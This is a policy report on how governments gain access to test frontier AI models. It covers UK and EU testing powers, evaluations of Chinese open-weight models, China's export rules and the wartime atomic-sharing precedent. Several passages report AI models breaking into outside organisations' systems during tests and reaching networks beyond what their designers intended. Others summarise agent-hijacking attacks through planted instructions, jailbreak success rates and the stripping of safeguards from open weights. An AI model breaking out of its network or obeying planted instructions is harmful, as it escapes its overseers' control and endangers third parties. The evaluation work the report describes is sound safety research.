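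A model that can do this has found a way into the network that its designers did not intend to leave. This is close to the ability that made American officials want to go first, and a British government body was measuring it, with the safeguards off, within about two months of the hold. That has some significance, even though the report's date does not show whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did. OpenAI released the model in November and the report followed within weeks, so the testing could have taken place before or after the release. The institute did have GPT-6 Astra early, but that was before the reversal and may have been for different tests.

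Anthropic's November release would be a better guide to whether the old arrangement has returned, since Anthropic is the company that had withheld a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cyber security or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through programmes the company had recently expanded. This sounds more open than September's list of American organisations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the safety document released with the models, has a section on a report by METR about what Mythos 5.2 can do. METR is a private American evaluator, so its involvement is not evidence of whether a foreign government had access. A British test of Mythos 5.2 before 9 November would show that Anthropic had resumed its earlier practice, but no such test is confirmed.

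## Laws that let a government demand to test foreign models

Britain relied on the goodwill of developers and the White House for early access, and it temporarily lost some of that access in September 2026. The European Union has tried to make access a legal right. Since 2 August 2026, EU officials have been able to demand access to AI models, including American ones, and fine developers that refuse. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

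### How the European powers work

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), demand to test general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. This applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Companies that offer the most advanced models have extra duties because the Act treats those models as a possible "systemic risk".

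Article 91 lets the AI Office require documents from a developer, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data. If these do not show whether the developer is complying with the Act, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its request for access must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market.

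The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Blocking an evaluation is itself punishable, according to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the European Commission's *Article 92*, an official text current to 27 July, shows no change to the evaluation power. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a separate measure also from July, made the power much more specific. It lists what the Commission can request, including source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission's staff or experts may inspect and alter the system while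 it is running, and may receive every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also order a developer to stop logging the tests, a protection the UK institute has had to negotiate.

On paper, this is deeper access than the UK institute is known to have received from any American developer. The AI Office does not appear to have used it yet. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, asking how developers secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release.

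By mid-October the AI Office had also sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If their answers to the requests are also inadequate, the office will have grounds to demand access to the models.

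The AI Office may struggle to make good use of its powers, since access to a model's weights is of little use without staff who can analyse them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff at about the same time. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Outside experts could fill part of the gap, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

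### Whether the powers reach a model before release

The Next Web reported that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in the EU. Article 92 contains no provision for this, and other parts of the Act make the claim doubtful. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer's obligations apply once the model is on the market.

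*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission taking a broader view, that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks lasts "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori replied that the Act is "product legislation", focused on when a product enters the market, and that nobody has settled how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

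The two positions may be compatible. Once a company sells a model in Europe, the AI Office could perhaps ask about everything that has happened since training began and punish any carelessness it finds. That would give developers a reason to be careful before release, but it would not give European testers access to the model before then.

A model might also count as being on the market before the public can use it. Developers often put new models to work internally first, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, works out how the Act could cover this:

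1. A developer rarely uses a bare model. It builds the model into a system, such as a coding agent with tools and permissions.
2. When the developer's own staff start using that system, the developer has arguably "put it into service", even though it has no outside customers.
3. Under Recital 97, a developer that puts its own model into service inside its own system has placed the model on the market.

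If this is right, the AI Office could demand a model weeks or months before its release. But the same recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act may also cover internal use only if it takes place in the EU, so an American developer could try to stay outside the Act by keeping a new model away from its European offices. Pistillo finds the argument plausible but considers the question open, and there is no ruling on it yet.

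The implementing regulation also lets the Commission, in urgent cases, keep a model off the European market while it investigates, if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the rules. A developer worried about its launch date might prefer to let European testers in early. But such evidence is hard to find in a model the Commission has never seen.

### The Code of Practice and "appropriate access"

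Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Meta has not, so it can expect more requests for information.

Under the code, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but RUSI points out that the code does not define the term. One developer could offer a week of black-box testing, another could offer a version of the model with its safeguards off, and both could call their access appropriate. The July regulation largely solves this problem for the Commission's own evaluations, because each formal demand must specify the technical means and the deadline. It does not settle what access developers should give other evaluators.

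RUSI also reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. That is understandable, since its findings can lead to a fine, whereas the UK institute has no power to punish a developer. A legal right to test may therefore make voluntary access harder to get, which is a serious drawback if the right does not begin until a model is released.

### Europe's attempts to get Claude Mythos

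When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commission's enforcement powers were four months away. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier noted that Anthropic had promised to follow the Code of Practice. He argued that the code covered risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). That promise required Anthropic to assess the risks of Mythos, but not to let the Commission assess them.

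The Commission asked for access to Mythos for weeks, and by 11 May its officials had met Anthropic four or five times without getting the model. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to the AI Office, European governments and businesses, along with security briefings from its engineers. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier welcomed the offer and said the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed" once the powers took effect in August.

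Anthropic may have had practical reasons to withhold Mythos from the EU's AI Office. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Schaefer (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Harry Law, who suggested that the company might want only the best outside testers, with little risk of a leak and little bureaucracy. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas the UK institute had a proven record. Schaefer also reports that Washington opposed any wider sharing of Mythos. If that is right, even a more experienced AI Office might still have had to wait.

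At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, its programme for letting selected organisations test Mythos before a wider release. ENISA would be the first EU agency to get the model, according to sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American export order of 12 June came before ENISA had access. On 1 July, the day after the order ended, the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

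ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had launched the model's successor, Mythos 5.1. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only a week earlier, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It is unclear how deep ENISA's access to either model was, or whether it could pass its findings to the AI Office.

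Anthropic offered the access in May, before the Commission could compel anything, and the main obstacle after that was apparently the American government. The new powers therefore may not explain the access, even though it came within six weeks of their start. The access went to ENISA, which cannot fine Anthropic under the AI Act. That fits RUSI's point about regulators, although a cybersecurity agency was also a natural choice for a programme about finding security flaws.

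The UK institute had tested Mythos Preview by April, though it had no legal power. This suggests that a good technical reputation and close ties with the developers helped more in getting access in 2026 than a legal right that was about to take effect. The comparison is not a fair test of the AI Act, though, because the Commission could not yet enforce the law.

### The British debate on compulsory testing

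British ministers have defended the voluntary system while keeping open the option of a law. On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Narayan also said that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

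That was a reasonable case for leaving the system alone, but it weakened in September, when the institute missed Mythos 5.1 and the White House intervened. In October the government tabled its amendment on powers to inspect AI companies, but it has not become law.

A British law would also have to define what developers must submit. eWeek asks whether a compulsory test should cover only the underlying model or also the agent built from it, with its tools, passwords and network access. A test of the model alone could have missed the behaviour in the institute's July incident, because that behaviour depended on internet access.

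The best argument for compulsion is that a developer currently faces few consequences for refusing a British request. If the law required access, a company asked by the White House to hold back a model would at least have to weigh a British penalty against American displeasure. The duty would also apply to developers that have never volunteered anything, so the cooperative ones would not bear the burden alone.

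But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company could find it easier to delay a British launch than to submit to a test it disliked. The institute might also lose the frank exchanges that come with voluntary work if its findings could lead to penalties. No British law could have overridden the June export order, and an American company facing conflicting demands would probably obey its own government.

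### What leverage remains over a state developer

The EU's powers to demand testing work mainly by threatening a company's business in Europe, which a nationalized developer might not have. A government that took over a developer to control a dangerous or militarily useful model might never want to sell that model abroad, and the EU cannot withdraw a model that is not offered in Europe. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the AI Office would almost certainly have no authority over a model that a state kept for its army and intelligence agencies.

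If the state did sell its models in Europe, it would have less to fear from a fine than a private company would, because it could pay it with public funds. It could also retaliate. When the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened tariffs. He would presumably react at least as strongly to a fine on a company his government owned.

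Nationalization would also remove one source of EU leverage. If the US government forbids a private developer to give Europeans access while the EU's AI Office demands it, the developer risks a large fine and so has a strong reason to press the US government for an exemption. A nationalized developer would have little reason or freedom to do so.

Europe would regain some leverage if the state wanted European customers. The exemption covers only models used exclusively for defence or security, so a government could not use it to shield a model that it also sold to European hospitals. State-owned firms can want foreign sales enough to accept foreign inspectors, as Chinese aircraft and vaccine makers have done.

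If a nationalized developer sold a restricted public version of a secret model in Europe, much as Anthropic sold Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, the AI Office could argue that the underlying model was also on the European market. It could then demand the weights, or a version with the safeguards off, because the July regulation bars technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation. This argument is untested, and a government determined to protect its secrets could avoid the risk by keeping both versions out of Europe. That would deny European customers the public model without giving European testers any more access.

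The Act also covers some AI systems based outside the EU if people in the EU use their output. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer that shares an internal system's research results with its European staff. A state that used a secret model to design products for Europe might conceivably fall under the same rule. But the AI Office would have to discover that the model existed, and then enforce a demand against a foreign government that might have no assets in Europe to seize. The Office would probably do better to offer that government something in return for access.

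## Foreign testing of Chinese and state-funded models

American and British government testers have evaluated a series of Chinese models since 2025, apparently without needing to offer the Chinese government anything in return. The developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download them. These developers are not nationalized, and Z.ai, for example, is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. But Chinese officials have become more involved in deciding what the companies may send abroad, and in October 2026 they proposed export controls that could cover the strongest models.

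### The American evaluations

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the US institute to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

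The differences in security were much larger. In an "agent hijacking" attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it do something its user did not ask for. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

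Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, cited the report as evidence that "American AI dominates". Readers might reasonably suspect from this that CAISI was looking for bad news about Chinese products. Its later work gives some reassurance. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it chose its benchmarks in advance and included private ones that the model was unlikely to have trained on. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

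The private tests affected the results. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old, while the institute found it about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of mathematics problems, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

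The institute calculated the eight months with a method from educational testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

Statisticians find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then check when the leading American models reached the tested model's ability. On the institute's published scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are roughly 14 times V4 Pro's.

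### The British comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined how long open models take to match the hacking abilities of closed ones. Staff gave V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from non-expert to expert level. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

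The institute also ran each model ten times through "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack it had used on Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 got as far through the attack as a closed model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it was released.

The institute estimated from these results that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It gave the simulated attacks less weight because it had few of them, and because a model may stall on a long task due to poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The gap may be slightly smaller than estimated, since staff had not tuned their methods to the open models.

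A shorter gap is more worrying when the open model is also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

The two institutes agreed closely about GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6. The institutes' estimates for V4 Pro differ more, but the American figure of eight months covers five subjects, while the British one covers only cyber attacks.

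### Published weights and the exception of Kimi K3

For the GLM-5.2 assessment, the US institute downloaded Z.ai's and DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. Neither the US nor the UK institute used the developers' own services, so the two Chinese companies did not have to agree to the tests or know about them.

The Beijing developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They therefore seem to have tested the model on someone else's servers, and they wrote that the hosting arrangement had limited them to a small selection of tests. They did not explain how they got access. Moonshot may have helped, or the institutes may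 have signed up as customers.

Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. TechInformed reported the results after Moonshot released the weights.

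The institutes got access to Kimi K3 after its launch but before its weights were public. None of these evaluations was a pre-deployment test, and they provide no evidence that a foreign government has had access to a Chinese model before release. A private test is still possible, because the UK government does not generally disclose which models its institute has had access to.

A Chinese developer would gain little from giving the US institute pre-deployment access, since the institute looks for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI and publishes what it finds. The UK institute might be more welcome, but it published the Kimi K3 results jointly with its US counterpart.

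### What open weights replace

Once a model's weights are public, neither the developer nor its government can stop foreign evaluators from testing it. Evaluators can keep the model indefinitely, and no company can log their questions or cut the testing short.

An evaluator running an open model gets deeper access than American developers are known to give. It can examine the model's internal workings, train it further or remove its refusals. The US institute did not remove refusals from the Chinese models it tested, but noted that anyone running an open model can bypass its safeguards. To test American models without their outer filters, the institute needed the developers to turn the filters off.

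An evaluator that reports only after launch loses most of the early warning that makes pre-deployment testing worthwhile. The US institute published its findings on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, 36 days after launch. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after launch, and its Kimi K3 findings took a week. A hostile hacker could have started using any of these models on the first day. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. Z.ai could now correct that only in a later version.

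Testing American models gives Britain its best warning of what Chinese models will soon be able to do. The UK institute describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for defenders, but defenders can use that time only if someone tells them what the closed models can do. The American model Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 did so three months later. If the White House cut off British testing of American models again, Britain would also lose much of its ability to forecast the capabilities of freely downloadable Chinese models.

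Evaluators cannot use open weights to test a model that the developer has not released, and open weights do not come with the developer's advice on how to run the model. Z.ai had published a recommended prompt for mathematics problems, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower when the US institute left it out. The testers could find that prompt online, but there may be other details that only the developer knows. To check its setup, the institute had to reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

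### How the Chinese government influences its developers

Foreign evaluators can test this way only while Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, which may not be the companies' decision alone. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The commerce ministry led the talks, which involved companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

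The talks began in the same month as the American export order on Anthropic's models. The order would have given Chinese officials a convenient precedent, though the timing may be a coincidence.

The models' answers also seem to reflect official Chinese views. When CAISI, the US institute, questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. Moonshot may have trained the model to be acceptable in China, so the result is weak evidence of how much say officials have over who tests it.

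On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (Ministry of Commerce, 2026, *Announcement No. 48*). The public had until 15 November to comment, so the final list may differ.

The two ministries also introduced a temporary rule, effective immediately. Until the final list is in force, a company must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including by licensing it for use abroad. It must name the recipient and country and explain what the technology is for. Companies have to work out for themselves whether the rule applies to them.

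Registration may already work as a form of permission. ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, the two developers had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The word "obtained" suggests that they did not have these rights before. Neither company had confirmed the report.

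### What the draft controls would mean for a foreign evaluator

China's draft export rules would ban exports of some AI technologies and restrict others, which companies could export only with a licence. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the restrictions could cover models with certain world-leading abilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both over that size.

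The ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure. It would also cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted rather than banned. These cyber abilities are among those foreign evaluators most want to measure.

For restricted models, a foreign evaluator's position would depend on where the model runs. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told reporters that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table applies the spokesperson's answers to the ways an institute might test a restricted model.

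| Route to the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Querying it through the developer's website, app or programming interface | No export licence |
| Downloading weights that are already public | No export licence |
| Downloading weights from a new open release | The developer needs a licence, which should be close to automatic |
| Running an unreleased copy on the institute's own servers | The developer needs a licence |

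AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the Chinese draft distinguishes deploying a model overseas from giving access through a programming interface. The draft is more permissive on remote access than the American order of June, which treated a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export.

The spokesperson's statement about remote access was not limited to models already on sale, so on paper a Chinese developer could let a foreign institute query an unreleased model without an export licence. Other laws might prevent this, and officials could discourage such access informally, as the White House did in September 2026.

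Deeper access before release would be harder to arrange. The ministry promised near-automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. A developer might present a safety test as joint research, but the ministry's spokesperson did not mention government testing. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, would get more favourable terms for exports connected with training, sharing technology and writing common rules. A British or American institute could benefit only if its country joined.

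The rule on open releases would matter most to the institutes, which have relied on open weights so far. The exemption covers only technology that is already public. A developer publishing a new restricted model would need a licence, although the ministry says it would issue one almost as soon as the developer applies. The requirement would still let officials stop a particular release. If they did, foreign evaluators would lose access to that model along with everyone else, and would have no working relationship with its developer to fall back on.

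The proposed ban is the closest parallel to a secret state-owned model. The ministry's assurance about remote access refers only to restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could let foreigners query a banned one. A government that forbids the export of a defence agent would probably also object to a foreign intelligence service querying it.

According to Chan, China and the United States were setting up a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. This would give each side some warning after something had gone wrong, but it would not let either side test the other's models.

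### Models built with public money elsewhere

Some governments have funded their own models and published the weights. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, makes Falcon. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with details of its training data.

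Any foreign institute can test these models by downloading them, much as three institutes did with Meta's Llama in 2024. Because this requires no permission, even many such tests would reveal little about whether Singapore, Abu Dhabi or Switzerland would give a foreign evaluator access to a model they wanted to keep private.

These governments also had good reasons to publish. A model for Thai or Indonesian is more useful when companies across the region can adapt it, and the Swiss universities wanted to let other researchers study how they had built theirs. By contrast, a government that takes over a leading developer because its models can break into foreign networks would want as few people as possible to have the weights.

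The models are also much less powerful than the ones governments worry about. The larger version of Apertus had 70 billion parameters at release, less than 4% of the size at which China proposes to restrict exports. Size is a crude measure of ability, but Switzerland clearly did not give away a military advantage by releasing them.

The Chinese draft is better evidence of how a state would treat a secret project, because in it a single government decides what to share. The draft would allow most AI technology to be exported freely, require licences for the largest and most capable models, and ban exports of models built for defence or trained on the most sensitive state data.

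## British access to the American atomic bomb programme, 1943 to 1958

During the Second World War, the US government ran the atomic bomb project, owned its plants and hid it from most of Congress, but British scientists worked inside it. Britain lost this access in 1946 and regained it in 1958, after building its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. This history is the closest precedent for an ally seeking access to another state's secret AI programme, and it involves the same two governments as most disputes over AI testing.

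### How Britain fell behind

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and might take as little as two years to build. No other country had got that far. In October President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill, the prime minister, suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill didn't reply until December, and nothing came of the offer. Andrew Brown, in a chapter for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that the British believed they were ahead in the science and that an imperial outlook led them to overlook the economics. British officials also worried about American security, although a Soviet spy in Britain had given Moscow the MAUD report.

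A year later the American effort, the Manhattan Project, had overtaken the British one. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little or nothing to bring to a merger. By then Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who advised Roosevelt on science, had decided that they no longer needed British help. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, saw little reason to share when the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work".

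In December Roosevelt agreed to limit the exchange to what Britain could use during the war. The Americans stopped sharing information on bomb design, the properties of plutonium and some methods of producing the materials. The British retaliated by keeping their scientists at home, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything.

British officials estimated that building a bomb alone would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and that the bomb would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe. They unanimously preferred to approach the Americans again. By March 1943 Bush and Conant had found specific uses for British help. They wanted James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and one or two others to advise on bomb design, and an American contractor wanted British comments on a uranium plant. These needs were narrow, but they gave Churchill's appeals to Roosevelt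 a better chance of success.

### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), it created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, and divided information into three categories. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could discuss every part of the project. Scientists could exchange research fully, but only with people working on the same part of the problem. For large plants, on which the Americans had spent by far the most, the committee would approve exchanges case by case if they would help finish the bomb sooner.

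In return, Britain let the US president decide what commercial benefit it could draw from atomic energy after the war. Each government also needed the other's consent to share atomic information with a third country. When the US government discovered in 1944 that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France, Britain broke the promise to satisfy the Americans. But the agreement also gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, since neither country could use it against anyone else without the other's consent.

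British scientists had to wait for access to the American laboratories after the leaders signed the agreement. Chadwick and three colleagues arrived in North America on the day of the signing, expecting to begin work, but American officials did not learn its terms for another two weeks, and the scientists went home. Detailed rules took effect only in December.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held much of the practical power, and he used the agreement's vague wording to limit people to the information their own jobs required. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) finds that full cooperation with the Montreal Laboratory, a British and Canadian reactor project, required both his support and a change in the laboratory's leadership. The table shows how uneven access was.

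| Part of the programme | British access during the war |
|---|---|
| Bomb design at Los Alamos | A resident mission, four of whose members led research groups |
| Uranium separation by gaseous diffusion, in New York | A team helped to develop the process |
| Electromagnetic uranium separation, at Berkeley | A team whose leader was the laboratory's deputy director |
| Research reactors at Argonne and Oak Ridge | Data for the Montreal Laboratory, under a 1944 arrangement |
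| Plutonium production reactors at Hanford | No data for the Montreal Laboratory |
| Plutonium chemistry and separation | No data for the Montreal Laboratory |

Groves let foreigners help design the bomb at Los Alamos because he needed them, but he refused to tell the scientists in Montreal how to separate plutonium. The Montreal scientists were studying heavy-water reactors, and they became less useful once the Americans had a working graphite reactor. Any reactor they built was also unlikely to affect the war.

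Chadwick, who led the British mission, gave up hope of a separate British bomb during the war and tried to meet every request for help from Groves, which meant taking scientists away from other war work. The British learned a great deal in exchange, and one of them, William Penney, later led the design of Britain's own bomb.

The mission also included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. Another Soviet agent reported details of the Quebec Agreement to Moscow on 4 September 1943, almost four years before Congress heard about the agreement. The details probably came from Fuchs.

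### Why the exchange ended in 1946

Roosevelt and Churchill made a second promise in September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Its main term was that the two governments would continue their full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, after the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (quoted in a State Department memorandum from the early 1950s by Gordon Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*).

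Only two of Roosevelt's advisers knew about this paper. After he died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it with naval papers, not recognising "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project. The British sent a photocopy, but Groves questioned whether the document was genuine.

Harry Truman, the new president, made his own promise in November 1945, when he signed a memorandum with Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, and the Canadian prime minister. It called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Attlee took this to include the information Britain needed to build reactors, since Britain had given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that he had meant basic science, and that nobody had told him he was committing the United States to help with a plutonium plant.

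American officials also objected that the United Nations Charter might require them to register a new agreement, and that the publicity could upset talks on international control of atomic weapons. They doubted it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Attlee complained, with some justice, that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on work that would benefit Britain.

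The exchange was therefore already failing when Congress took up the subject. A spy case then made the exchange very hard for American officials to defend. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of Soviet espionage, and a British court convicted Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal Laboratory. On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor.

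The Act made it illegal to pass "restricted data" on atomic energy to any foreign country, including Britain. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008) reports that there was no technical cooperation until 1948 and extremely little until 1955. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before.

Most members of Congress did not know they were overriding a promise, because nobody had told them about the agreements at Quebec and Hyde Park. Their later reaction suggests that they would not have made an exception for Britain even if they had known. When Congress's atomic energy committee received an oral summary of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, members were furious that a foreign government had a veto over American bombs, and pressed Truman to get rid of it.

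### The uranium bargain of 1948

Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Under a temporary arrangement from July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain soon had far more than it needed, while the American programme did not have enough. In November 1947 the Truman administration consulted the same congressional committee and reopened negotiations, mainly to obtain more ore.

The resulting document, the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948, gave the United States most of the available uranium and ended the British veto by replacing the Quebec Agreement. The three governments agreed to exchange information in nine areas, but only as far as their national laws allowed. The McMahon Act therefore still limited American sharing, and Arneson acknowledged that the United States shared less than Britain would have liked.

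Britain got little in return for its ore, which was its best bargaining asset. But its negotiators were in a weak position, because Britain could not yet use the ore and American officials could not legally provide the information it wanted in exchange.

### British bombs and the 1958 agreement

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb, partly because the Americans had cut off British access to their programme. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos gave the project a strong start, although they had gaps in their knowledge, notably about working with plutonium metal. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

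British leaders hoped the test would impress Washington enough to restore the partnership, but it did not. The following month the United States tested the first true hydrogen bomb, which left Britain several years behind again. The exposure of Fuchs in 1950 had also damaged Britain's reputation. Even before that, in a September 1949 poll, 72% of Americans agreed that their country should not share its atomic secrets with England.

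Reminding the Americans of their wartime promises did not help either. In 1951 Churchill asked Truman for permission to publish the Quebec Agreement, and Truman refused. Churchill, by then prime minister again, read it out in the House of Commons in April 1954. *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, an entry in the UK Parliament's treaty records, cites a government paper from that year. The McMahon Act's main restrictions on weapon design stayed in place until 1958.

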